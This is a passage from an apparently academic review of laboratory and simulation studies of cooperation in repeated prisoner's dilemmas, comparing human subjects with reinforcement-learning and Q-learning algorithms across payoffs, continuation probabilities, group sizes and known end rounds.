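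According to the altruism formula, a little concern for a human partner could produce such a gap. At δ = 0.55, cooperation becomes risk dominant for a player who values her partner's earnings at 4% of her own. At δ = 0.4, the threshold is 18%. If people have this much concern for each other and none for a machine, altruism could account for most of the difference between the first two columns at the lower continuation probabilities. The formula explains the gap at δ = 0.85 less well, because a selfish player should cooperate there too if she thinks her opponent has a one in six chance of playing Grim. Some participants may have felt freer to take advantage of a machine.

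Human pairs in this experiment cooperated unusually often at the two lower values of δ. In the pooled data, about a quarter of experienced subjects cooperated where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant. Blonski and colleagues suggest that people on Prolific have less formal training than the university students in earlier experiments, and may be more like the general population. If so, the benchmark for human cooperation depends on who is sampled, and an AI agent that cooperates half the time in such a game is not obviously more cooperative than people.

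### What the optimizer learnt

The optimizer was a reinforcement learning algorithm, which tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn more. It based each choice on what both players had done in the first and previous rounds. It never cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.4 or 0.55 and always did at 0.85. Blonski and colleagues conclude that it cooperates if and only if δ is above the risk-dominance threshold, and that it learned this theoretical criterion from data about people.

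Three values of δ can't establish this, because the algorithm's switch to cooperation could lie anywhere between 0.55 and 0.85, not just at the threshold of 0.58. Its behaviour also has a simpler explanation. If we treat the people who opened with cooperation as Grim players, cooperating pays when their share exceeds the basin of Always Defect. From the lowest δ to the highest, the shares were 41%, 53% and 77%, and the basins are 92%, 56% and 14%. The best reply is therefore to defect at the two lower values and cooperate at the highest, which is what the algorithm did. The comparison is close at δ = 0.55. If 60% of people had opened with cooperation there, the best reply would have been to cooperate, even though cooperation would still not have been risk dominant. An experiment with a more trusting population could therefore distinguish the two explanations.

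Human participants adapted to the optimizer mainly through experience. They knew from the start that it was designed to maximize its own profit, but more than half opened with cooperation in the first supergame. At the two lower values of δ, that share fell sharply in the second supergame and was close to zero by the tenth.

At δ = 0.85, participants opened with defection 43% of the time, although the optimizer always opened with cooperation. They earned 87 points on average, almost as much as the 90 for mutual cooperation, while the optimizer earned 56. These payoffs suggest that the defections were different from the failure to cooperate that Duffy and colleagues saw at δ = 0.7. The optimizer apparently punished defection too weakly to deter it, and the many people who took advantage of this may have understood their opponent quite well.

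### How much of human cooperation is preference?

Comparing the three kinds of opponent roughly divides the cooperation between people at δ = 0.4, where it is an equilibrium but very risky, into three parts. People opened with cooperation 41% of the time against each other. The rate was 15 percentage points lower against a machine that made similar choices to a person's, a difference that concern for another person might explain. It was another 16 points lower against a machine that always opened with defection, and this part depended on the chance of meeting a cooperator. The last 10 points remained even though cooperating with this machine lost money and helped nobody. At δ = 0.55 the three parts were 23, 22 and 8 points.

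These are high estimates of the effect of preference, because they attribute to it the whole difference in cooperation between playing a person and playing a computer that imitates one. Even so, preference accounts for less than half of the cooperation at either value of δ. People with a preference of that size would also still respond to the game. Human pairs cooperated 36 points more at δ = 0.85 than at δ = 0.4, and Dreber and colleagues' subjects cooperated more when cooperating gave their partners more, whether or not they were generous with strangers.

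Most people did little calculating, however. Duffy and colleagues' subjects had all the relevant numbers, but their behavior changed gradually across a threshold where the best choice switches abruptly. Blonski and colleagues' participants had to lose money to the optimizer several times before they stopped cooperating with it. People mostly learn which choices are profitable by trying them, so an experiment that stops after one or two supergames will record a good deal of cooperation that is neither generous nor profitable.

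## Predicting cooperation after the meta-analysis, 2018 to 2025

If people learn by trial and error which choices earn more, a model of that learning should be able to forecast, before a group makes any choices, how much it will cooperate. Forecasting is a stricter test than the meta-analysis applied, because a flexible enough formula will fit almost any results that are already known. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder attempted such forecasts for the repeated games in the meta-analysis and 58 sessions from four later papers.

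Their data cover 161 sessions, 2,612 participants and 232,298 choices, with no one-shot games. Over all rounds, participants cooperated 10.5% of the time where cooperation was not an equilibrium, 18.6% where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 53.6% where it was risk dominant. The 10.5% figure comes from 20 sessions. It is not directly comparable with the meta-analysis's 14%, which is a first-round rate mostly from one-shot games, but the enlarged data provide no evidence that repeating the game increases cooperation where cooperation is not an equilibrium.

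### Learning which opening pays

In the model, a simulated player's choice from round 2 of a supergame onwards depends only on the previous round. She cooperates with probability 99.5% if both players cooperated, 35.5% if only one did, and 1.2% if neither did. These probabilities are the same for every player and every game, so differences in cooperation between games can only start in round 1.

The probability that a player cooperates in round 1 is

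1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βΔ + x))).

Here Δ is the amount by which δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold, and x is the player's experience, which starts at zero. After each supergame, x rises by λV if she opened with cooperation and falls by λV if she opened with defection, where V is her total payoff on the scale that sets mutual defection to 0. The estimates are α = −0.268, β = 1.291 and λ = 0.182.

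In a game with g = ℓ = 2 and δ = 0.8, Δ is zero and every player starts with a 43.3% chance of cooperating. The table shows how one supergame of five rounds changes that chance. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder work out the first two cases, and the others follow from the formula.

| What happened | Total payoff V | Chance of opening with cooperation next time |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated throughout | 5 | 65.6% |
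| She defected on a cooperator, then both defected | 3 | 30.6% |
| She cooperated with a defector, then both defected | −2 | 35% |
| Both defected throughout | 0 | 43.3% |

A player in this model does not calculate an equilibrium or have beliefs about her partner. She repeats openings that earned a positive total and avoids those that lost money. Since V is a total, a cooperative supergame of ten rounds reinforces cooperation twice as much as one of five, while the profit from cheating a partner who then stops cooperating does not depend on the game's length. This would explain why people cooperate more after long supergames even when they know and understand δ.

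The rules of the game have little direct effect on the simulated players. Raising Δ from 0 to 0.3 increases cooperation in the first round of the first supergame only from 43% to 53%. By the last supergame, learning accounts for about 88% of the differences in predicted first-round cooperation between treatments.

### Forecasts for new sessions

To test the model, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder divided the sessions into ten sets and predicted each set with parameters estimated from the other nine. The simulated players faced the same payoffs, δ and supergame lengths as the real ones, but the simulation used none of the real players' choices or earnings. They also ran two harder tests. In one, they divided the games into five groups by how favourable each game was to cooperation, and predicted each group from the other four. In the other, they used the first halves of some sessions to predict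 the second halves of others.

They report mean squared errors. Taking square roots gives the typical error in a session's cooperation rate, in percentage points.

| Method | New sessions | New kinds of game | Second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Regression on Δ alone | 13.7 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
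| Learning model | 11.7 | 13.3 | 14.8 |

On new sessions, the model and the best machine-learning method are practically tied. The model's lead is larger in the two harder tests but narrowly misses statistical significance in both. A model with six parameters and a crude learning rule can therefore match much more flexible methods on these data. Machine learning usually needs far more than 161 sessions, however, so the model may still be missing some predictable variation.

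The result is also relevant to Breitmoser's dispute with Dal Bó and Fréchette about whether people follow fixed strategies. Models in which players learn to choose between Always Defect, tit-for-tat and similar strategies predicted significantly worse, with typical errors of 13 to 15 points. Breitmoser's description of later rounds is therefore better for forecasting averages, but it may not describe how any one person decides. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder suggest that players may be unsure what to do after a round in which only one of them cooperated.

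### Why strategic risk predicts cooperation

The learning model can explain why the basin of Always Defect predicts cooperation without assuming that people weigh up their trust in each other. For each session, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder compared the average payoffs from supergames that participants opened with cooperation and with defection. When Δ was negative, opening with defection earned more in all but one session, and first-round cooperation in these sessions fell over time. When Δ was between 0 and 0.15, the two openings earned about the same on average, and first-round cooperation stayed near 50%. When Δ was above 0.15, opening with cooperation generally earned more, and first-round cooperation rose.

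A measure of strategic risk can thus predict behaviour because it predicts which first move will earn more in a group that contains both cooperators and defectors. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used Δ because it predicted slightly better than the basin, but the two are so closely correlated that the explanation should hold for both.

When the two openings earn about the same, cooperation depends heavily on chance. In sessions with Δ between 0 and 0.15, average cooperation ranged from 15% to 70%, excluding the top and bottom 5% of sessions. Simulated sessions had nearly as wide a range, from 21% to 65%, although all the simulated players followed the same rule. The variation persists with more practice. For Dal Bó and Fréchette's treatment with δ = 0.5 and R = 48, the model's median forecast after 10,000 supergames is 40%, but forecasts for individual groups of 14 range from 0% to 79%.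 One or two sessions of such a game are therefore weak evidence of how people usually play it.

Learning from experience can make individuals look more different than they are. Some simulated players keep defecting even in games that favour cooperation, because their early defections happened to earn high payoffs. Adding a second type of player with different parameters hardly improved the forecasts. Some of the lasting differences between subjects that the meta-analysis could not explain may therefore come from early luck rather than character.

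### More than two players

In a larger group, each player has to guess what more people will do. Vespa and colleagues (Boczoń is the first author of the 2024 version) used this to test the basin of attraction in games where two versions of the measure give different predictions.

A player in their games received the full benefit of cooperation only if everyone else cooperated. Mutual cooperation paid $20 and mutual defection $11. Defecting when all the others cooperated gained an extra X dollars, and cooperating when anyone defected lost X, where X was 9 or 1. Dividing by the $9 benefit of cooperation gives g = ℓ = X/9. With δ = 0.75, a player should cooperate if the probability that all the others play Grim is at least

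Q = (X/9) × (1 − δ)/δ = X/27.

How confident she must be that each player will follow Grim depends on whether she thinks their choices are independent. If each of the other N − 1 players independently follows Grim with probability p, the chance that all of them do is p^(N−1), so the critical value of p is the (N − 1)th root of Q. If she expects them all to do the same thing, the critical value is Q, regardless of group size.

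Vespa and colleagues chose payoffs and group sizes that separate these two versions. Their 252 subjects played 20 supergames, and the cooperation rates below are for the last five.

| Players | X | Basin, independent choices | Basin, identical choices | Cooperation, round 1 | Cooperation, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
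| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 35.7% | 18.4% |

With X = $9, going from two players to four almost eliminated cooperation. The equilibrium threshold is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't explain the fall, and neither can the version of the basin that ignores group size.

The version with independent choices predicts the direction of every change, but it also implies that games with the same basin produce the same cooperation. This was not true in round 1, when subjects cooperated much more if an attempt risked $1 than if it risked $9, even though the smaller loss was paired with a larger group, which made success less likely. In later rounds, the two games with a basin of 0.33 had similar cooperation rates, 45% and 41%. The rates in the other two games still differed, but no subject in either game saw everyone else cooperate in the last five supergames. Vespa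 and colleagues conclude that the basin predicts whether cooperation succeeds better than it predicts whether people attempt it.

They also tested whether subjects failed to cooperate because they doubted the others would, by letting them exchange messages before play. In a game where fewer than 1% of later choices had been cooperative, free conversation raised the rate to 80%, and first-round cooperation reached 95%. When they lowered δ until cooperation was only barely an equilibrium, conversation did not produce lasting cooperation, since talking can reassure people about each other's plans but doesn't remove the incentive to cheat.

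Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, examined more group sizes, from two to nine players. Each player's payoff depended on the share of the others who cooperated, so the gain from being the only defector, the loss from being the only cooperator and the equilibrium threshold did not change with group size. Subjects could change their action at any moment, and supergames lasted one minute on average.

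Cooperation averaged 57% in pairs and fell steadily with group size, to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three became more cooperative over the 21 supergames, but larger groups did not and rarely reached full cooperation. These results come from three sessions in which the same people played in groups of different sizes, but they agree with those of Vespa and colleagues, who used a different payoff rule and assigned different subjects to each treatment.

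The size of the basins is harder to determine because a game in continuous time has no obvious round length. The software updated every tenth of a second, which gives a δ of about 0.998 and, when g = ℓ = 1, a basin of about 0.45 in groups of nine. Cooperation would then be risk dominant in every group. But if people take a full second to respond to a defection, the same formula gives a basin of about 0.6 in groups of nine, where cooperation would no longer be risk dominant. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact threshold.

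Martínez-Martínez and Normann also compared two sets of payoffs with the same sum of g and ℓ, and hence the same risk-dominance threshold. At every group size, average cooperation was lower with g = 2 and ℓ = 1 than with g = 1 and ℓ = 2. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model implies such a difference when δ is well above the threshold, but they had too few suitable experiments to test it. In such games, a large temptation to defect (g) seems to reduce cooperation more than an equally large loss from being cheated (ℓ).

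In another treatment, subjects could choose any degree of cooperation with a slider. Cooperation was much lower than when they had only two options, even though they could have used the slider to build trust gradually at little risk.

### Moving in turn

Strategic uncertainty should also shrink if one player sees the other's choice before making her own. Suppose the first mover in each round doesn't know whether her partner plays Grim or Always Defect. If she defects, even a Grim partner sees it and defects in the same round, so she earns 0. She has no chance to exploit him. If she cooperates, she earns 1/(1 − δ) with a Grim partner and −ℓ with the other kind. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the probability of Grim is at least

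p = (1 − δ)ℓ / (1 + (1 − δ)ℓ).

In the 5-3-1-0 game at δ = 0.6, the trust the first mover needs is one sixth, compared with one half when both players move at once. The second mover needs even less trust at the start, because he already knows whether his partner has cooperated in this round. He can still gain by defecting on her, so moving in turn does not lower the δ he needs to cooperate.

Ghidoni and Suetens (2022) studied this change in theory and in the laboratory. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, that experiment and a separate study by Kartal and Müller both confirmed the predicted effect of the order of moves. Vespa and colleagues also attribute the effect to less strategic uncertainty. Together with the messages experiment, these findings are good evidence that doubt about the partner limits cooperation, and that the basin does not merely correlate with some other feature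 of the payoffs.

### A known last round

All these games have a cooperative equilibrium at the values of δ that interest us. A game with a known last round has none, because cooperation unravels from the end. Dal Bó's subjects still cooperated at the start of four-round games. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed his data along with data from four other experiments, for a total of 340 subjects, and then ran their own.

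They adapted the basin to a game of exactly H rounds. Two Grim players earn H each, Always Defect earns 1 + g against Grim, and Grim loses ℓ against Always Defect. The belief at which the two strategies earn the same is

p = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g).

Neither strategy is ideal here, because a player facing Grim would do even better by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. The formula only measures how trying to cooperate compares with never trying.

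In the older experiments, basin size alone accounted for first-round choices about as well as g, ℓ and H did together. But longer games almost always had smaller basins, so the data could not show whether length or basin size mattered. Direct comparisons between experiments don't show a clear pattern either. By the last supergame, 93% of subjects opened with cooperation in an experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Roth, where the basin was 0.26, but only 67% did in one by Cooper and colleagues, where it was 0.08.

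Embrey and colleagues therefore designed two games with different lengths and the same basin. Their subjects played 20 or 30 supergames, each against a randomly chosen partner.

| Rounds | g | ℓ | Basin of Always Defect | Round 1, supergames 1–15 | Round 1, supergames 16–30 | Last round, supergames 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2.83 | 1 | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
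| 4 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The eight-round game with a basin of 0.41 and the four-round game had the same cooperation rates in the first half of the experiment, and the later difference of 12 points was not statistically significant. The longer game should have produced more cooperation if, as is commonly argued, people cooperate in long games because they can't reason backwards through many rounds. With three sessions per treatment, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of length. Such an effect would still be small compared with that of the payoffs, since cooperation rates were 57% and 88% in games of equal length with different payoffs.

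### How cooperation unravels

Selten and Stoecker reported in 1986 that experience makes people defect sooner, and Andreoni and Miller reported the opposite in 1993. Embrey and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to two kinds of learning that happen at the same time.

Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most adopt a threshold strategy: they cooperate until a chosen round or until their partner defects, and defect from then on. The share of play that fits such a strategy rose from 60% in the first supergame to 85% in the last, and it rose in all the older experiments where Embrey and colleagues could measure it. Subjects who adopt a threshold strategy stop defecting haphazardly in early rounds, so the average first defection comes later.

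People learn to defect before their partners do. The best reply to someone who will defect from round 6 is to defect from round 5, and the best reply to that is to defect from round 4. In the easier eight-round game, among pairs that got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came one round earlier every ten supergames. This shift does not show in the average round of first defection until most people have settled on threshold strategies.

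The payoffs help to explain why the process is so slow. Suppose a player expects her partner to cooperate in this round but to defect in the next with probability q. Defecting now earns 1 + g, while waiting one round and then defecting earns 1 + (1 − q)(1 + g), so defecting now is better only if q is above 1/(1 + g). This threshold is one in four when g = 3 and one in two when g = 1, so she has less reason to defect early when g is smaller.

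Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each subject and used it to simulate much longer sessions. Cooperation soon fell below 10% in three of the four games. In the fourth, the easier eight-round game, more than 80% of players still cooperated in the first round after long experience, although that share was slowly falling after 1,000 supergames. When the researchers gave the same simulated players the harder payoffs, cooperation dropped below 10% in fewer than 50 supergames. Removing the most cooperative subjects made much less difference. The model can't establish whether cooperation in the easier game would eventually disappear.

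### When people cooperate without an equilibrium

Different incentives can reconcile the first-round cooperation rate of 88% with the finding that experienced people mostly stop cooperating where cooperation is not an equilibrium. In a game with a random ending and δ below the equilibrium threshold, defecting is the best reply even to a partner who will certainly play Grim. When the end is known, a player does best to open with cooperation if her partner will cooperate for at least two rounds as long as she does. Cooperation fails to be an equilibrium in that game only because of the unravelling argument.

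People learn to stop cooperating when defecting earns more against the partners they meet. In a random-ending game below the threshold at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium, they can discover this from every cooperative partner. In a game with a known end, they benefit from cooperating with a cooperative partner in the early rounds and learn to defect only from the last few. The equilibrium condition predicts experienced players' behaviour well in these random-ending games, but may do so in games with a known end only after hundreds of supergames.

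Altruism is not needed to explain the early cooperation. In the easier eight-round game, the group that cooperated 88% of the time in the first round did so only 3% of the time in the last, where a wish to help the partner would have mattered just as much. Even the most cooperative subject defected at least 34 times. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that selfish players may rationally cooperate for much of a finite game if they think their partner might be a conditional cooperator. The last round is therefore a better test of generosity than the first, whether the player is a person or an AI agent.

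## Learning algorithms in the same games, 2020 to 2026

Algorithms that learn only from their own payoffs can't cooperate out of generosity, so their behaviour shows how much cooperation the pursuit of payoffs can produce by itself. Economists took up this question because of pricing. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that pairs of simple learning algorithms often learnt to keep prices above the competitive level, and that prices fell temporarily after one of the pair deviated. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) had similar algorithms play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and compared them with people.

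### How Q-learning works

These algorithms use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. An algorithm that remembers one round distinguishes four situations: both players cooperated, both defected, only it cooperated, or only its partner did. It can cooperate or defect in each, so its table has eight entries.

In most rounds, the algorithm takes the action with the higher entry for the current situation. With probability ε it explores, choosing at random, so that it also learns about actions that look worse. After each round it updates one entry, the one for the action it has just taken:

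new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (payoff + δ × highest entry for the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest round gets. The term with the discount factor δ estimates everything the algorithm will earn from the next round onwards.

Suppose that δ = 0.75, α = 0.15 and mutual cooperation pays 40. Both players cooperated in the last round, and the algorithm's entry for cooperating again is 150, which is higher than its entry for defecting. If both cooperate again, the new entry is 0.85 × 150 + 0.15 × (40 + 0.75 × 150), or about 150.4. As long as this continues, the entry rises towards 160, the value of cooperating for ever. Against a Grim partner, defecting might earn 50 once and 25 a round from then on, so the entry for defecting would approach 125. The algorithm would then cooperate because cooperating is worth more than defecting, which is also why Grim is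 an equilibrium, although its rule includes neither strategies nor the partner's payoff.

A learning algorithm's estimates are less reliable when its partner is also learning, because they are partly based on how the partner used to play. The optimizer in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, the 2024 experiment by Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, did not have this problem because it learnt against an algorithm that only copied people's earlier choices.

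### Twelve games, played by people and by algorithms

Kasberger and colleagues took the payoffs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment and combined the three rewards for mutual cooperation (R) with four values of δ, which made twelve games. Human data already existed for eight of them. For the other four, in which R is 40 or 48 and δ is 0.9 or 0.95, they recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, who played up to 15 supergames each.

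For each game, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms. Each pair played one continuous game until neither algorithm had changed its preferred actions for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. The algorithms chose entirely at random at first and explored less and less over time. In the main version, random choices alone would try each entry in the table about 20 times on average, and in another version 1,000 times. The researchers then measured cooperation over 1,000 further rounds with learning and exploration turned off.

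| δ | R | Basin of Always Defect | People | Algorithms, 20 trials | Algorithms, 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 0.22 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 0.10 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
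| 0.9 | 40 | 0.09 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 48 | 0.06 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 0.03 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

These rates cover all rounds, so the human figures are not directly comparable with the first-round rates in the meta-analysis.

People cooperated more than the main version of the algorithms in all twelve games, and significantly more in eight. The gap at δ = 0.9 and R = 40 was not significant, even though it was 41 percentage points. That game had only six independent groups of people, and the algorithms' results varied widely. Their average of 39% does not describe a typical pair, because some pairs cooperated nearly always and others hardly ever.

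Both people and algorithms generally cooperated more when δ or the reward R was higher, but the algorithms needed much more favourable conditions than people did to cooperate. At δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where cooperation is risk dominant, people cooperated 60% of the time and the algorithms almost never did. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-3.5's cooperation did not respond to either δ or the reward.

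Kasberger and colleagues conclude that these algorithms cooperate only when cooperation is an equilibrium, as seems to be the case for experienced people. Only the game with δ = 0.5 and R = 32 tests this, because δ is above the equilibrium threshold in the other eleven. The algorithms never cooperated in that game, but they also never cooperated in the next two games in the table, where cooperation is an equilibrium. The result is therefore weak evidence that the equilibrium threshold itself affects whether they cooperate.

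People may cooperate more than the algorithms because they start differently, not because they are kinder. The algorithms begin by choosing at random, and since the best reply to a partner who ignores what you do is to defect, both players learn to defect before cooperation can emerge. People enter the laboratory after a lifetime of cooperating, and many cooperate at the start of their first supergame. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's simulated players also learn only from their own payoffs, yet they match human cooperation rates well, because they start with a fair chance of cooperating and usually respond in kind.

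### Exploration and changing partners

More exploration made the algorithms' cooperation depend more strongly on the game. With 1,000 chance trials per entry, cooperation fell in most of the less favourable games and rose in the three most favourable ones. At δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48, the algorithms cooperated slightly but significantly more than people. When they also remembered two rounds instead of one, they cooperated at least 96% of the time in the three most favourable games. With the same memory, they cooperated 3% of the time at δ = 0.75 and R = 48, compared with 68% for people. Whether algorithms cooperate more or less than people depends on settings that the designer chooses and that have no obvious human counterpart.

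People in the laboratory change partners after each supergame, but each algorithm trained with one partner throughout, so Kasberger and colleagues also ran a version in which groups of ten algorithms played supergames of random length and changed partners after each. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. The gap between people and algorithms is therefore wider when they play under similar rules, although training also took longer in these groups, which may explain some of the difference.

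### Cooperating without Grim

A Q-learner's Q-table shows its whole strategy, including what it would do in situations that no longer arise. Researchers have to estimate people's strategies from their choices. The table below gives the share of algorithms that learnt each listed strategy in the four games with new human data. The rest learnt other strategies. The algorithms had one round of memory and 20 chance trials per entry.

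| δ | R | Always Defect | Win-stay-lose-shift | Win-shift-lose-shift | Tit-for-tat | Always Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 43% | 18% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 48 | 3% | 15% | 56% | 8% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 23% | 18% | 9% | 19% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 3% | 10% | 64% | 6% | 7% |

Grim does not appear in these results, whereas variants of Grim and tit-for-tat accounted for 83% to 95% of the people in the same games. The most common strategy at R = 48 was win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two algorithms that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. Average cooperation fell from 66% to 60% when δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95 because this strategy became more common.

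Win-shift-lose-shift is never in equilibrium with itself. When both players are due to cooperate, either could defect and earn 50 instead of 48. Both would defect in the next round anyway and then cooperate again, so the defector would gain 2 points and lose nothing later. The algorithms fail to learn this because they rarely update their estimate of what follows a lone defection. That estimate may date from a time when both players always defected, which makes defecting alone look worse than it is. When Kasberger and colleagues kept exploration at 5% or more throughout training, fewer algorithms learnt the strategy, but some still did.

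With more exploration, win-stay-lose-shift became the most common strategy in these four games. At δ = 0.95 and R = 32, 92% of the algorithms that explored most played Always Defect. Win-stay-lose-shift is not an equilibrium there, although Kasberger and colleagues say it is, because g is 2.57 and would have to be no larger than δ. Grim would deter defection, but these algorithms did not learn it.

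Q-learning can produce strategies of the Grim type. When groups of ten algorithms changed partners, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and Grim-type strategies supported most of the little cooperation that remained.

### Do the same games favour people and algorithms?

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) compared Q-learners with the human data from the 2018 meta-analysis. Schaefer simulated 150,000 combinations of payoffs, δ, learning rate and exploration rate, with 100 pairs of algorithms for each. Across the 24 human treatments in which cooperation can be an equilibrium, people's first-round cooperation correlated with the algorithms' cooperation at above 0.8 from about the seventh supergame onward.

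In Kasberger and colleagues' twelve games, the cooperation rates of people and of the main algorithms have a correlation of about 0.87, so the algorithms tended to cooperate more in the games where people did. People still cooperated 29 percentage points more on average.

Schaefer also measured different things for the algorithms and the humans. For the algorithms, he counted pairs whose strategies return to cooperation after mutual defection, which excludes pairs of Grim players. He matched each human treatment with simulations that were similar on two summary measures but did not necessarily have the same payoffs. He left out every treatment in which cooperation is not an equilibrium, so his result does not cover games below the threshold.

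Schaefer also proposes a replacement for the basin of Always Defect. In a population of Grim and Always Defect players where the strategy that earns more spreads, the basin is the share of Grim players above which Grim takes over. His measure also accounts for how strongly payoffs push the population towards cooperation or defection on either side of that point. It separates cooperative from uncooperative Q-learners better than the basin does. The evidence that it also predicts people's behaviour better comes from the only treatment where the two measures disagreed, and he does not consider this conclusive.

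### Algorithms that never stop exploring

An algorithm that gradually stops exploring eventually settles on one strategy. Firms may want their algorithms to keep exploring because market conditions change. Two algorithms that keep exploring never settle permanently, so Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) ask in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* what share of the time the pair spends on cooperative strategies.

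Their answer depends on how easily chance can dislodge a pair from an equilibrium. Exploration makes the estimates fluctuate, and an algorithm changes its strategy when the worse action comes to look better. This is less likely if the worse action costs more. In a pair that plays win-stay-lose-shift, defecting gains g now and loses δ through the next round's punishment, so it costs δ − g. In a pair that always defects, cooperating costs the sucker's loss ℓ. If exploration is rare, the rule that Meylahn and Schäfer derive simplifies to δ − g > ℓ, or

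δ > g + ℓ.

The risk-dominance condition has the same form, δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g + ℓ. Its left side is larger because Grim punishes for ever, while win-stay-lose-shift punishes for only one round. In the 5-3-1-0 game, g + ℓ is 1.5, so cooperation is risk dominant from δ = 0.6, but these Q-learners should mostly defect at any δ. Grim hardly ever appeared in the simulations, as one would expect, because a single exploratory defection sets off its punishment.

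Meylahn and Schäfer tested the full rule, which includes the exploration rate, on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, running each simulation for 200 million rounds. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and always making the same guess earns at most 0.5. The rule scored about 0.95 at predicting whether a pair would spend most of its time in mutual defection, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Pairs that escape mutual defection often spend part of their time with only one of them cooperating.

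In Kasberger and colleagues' simulations with at least 5% exploration, the rule correctly predicts for ten of the twelve games whether cooperation exceeds 50%. One of the two failures, at δ = 0.75 and R = 48, is just above the boundary. The other is more serious, because the algorithms cooperated 74% of the time at δ = 0.95 and R = 40, where the rule predicts defection. Meylahn and Schäfer did not test values of δ above 0.85, because their simulations took too long to settle there.

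### Cooperation without memory

All the algorithms so far could punish because they remembered at least the last round. The Q-learners in Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) can't. Each stores only two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting, so it can't respond to what its partner has just done. Threats and promises are therefore impossible, and defecting always earns more than cooperating.

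In their game, two players have $2 each and decide whether to invest it in a shared pool, which grows by a known factor before they split it equally. If the pool grows by 80%, each player earns $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. If only one invests, she earns $1.80 and her partner earns $3.80. In scaled payoffs, g and ℓ are both 0.125. In simulations with 10% exploration, the algorithms learnt to defect when the pool grew little but cooperated most of the time when it grew a lot.

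The algorithms cooperate in cycles. While both cooperate, each earns $3.60 a round. Now and then one of them explores by defecting and earns $3.80, so its estimate of the value of defecting gradually rises above its estimate for cooperating, and it starts to defect regularly. Its partner now earns only $1.80 by cooperating and soon defects as well.

Both now earn $2 a round, and because they defect nearly all the time, their estimates for defecting fall quickly. With 10% exploration they cooperate in only about one round in 20, so their estimates for cooperating hardly change and still reflect the rounds when both cooperated. Cooperating soon looks better again, and both return to it at about the same time, so neither plays against a defector long enough to learn that cooperating with one pays $1.80.

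Banchio and Mantegazza use the term "spontaneous coupling" for the way the algorithms' estimates rise and fall together. The algorithms explore independently, but each one's payoffs depend on the other's choices. Each therefore ends up comparing the payoff from mutual cooperation with the payoff from mutual defection. To find the better action, it would have to compare cooperating with defecting while the other algorithm's choice stayed the same.

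They also derive how much exploration is enough to prevent such cooperation, for algorithms that start with identical estimates and make very small, frequent updates. In scaled payoffs, their condition for cooperation to persist becomes

(1 − ε)² > g/(1 + g).

The right side is the equilibrium threshold. The left side, normally δ, is here the probability that neither algorithm is exploring in a given round. With g = 0.125 the threshold is 1/9, so cooperation can persist unless ε is at least two thirds, far more than the 10% or less that researchers usually choose. Raising the temptation far enough would make cooperation disappear, much as it would if the algorithms cooperated only when cooperation is an equilibrium. Changing δ would not move this limit, because an algorithm without memory uses the same estimate of future payoffs for either action.

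Kasberger and colleagues limit their claim that cooperation must be an equilibrium to algorithms with memory, because memoryless ones can cooperate even when it is not. But algorithms with memory may also cooperate this way, through coupling. Kasberger and colleagues ran only one game below the equilibrium threshold, and in it the gain from defecting on a cooperator was more than two and a half times the benefit of mutual cooperation. They did not test a game with a small temptation to defect and a δ low enough that cooperation is still not an equilibrium, where coupling might be more likely.

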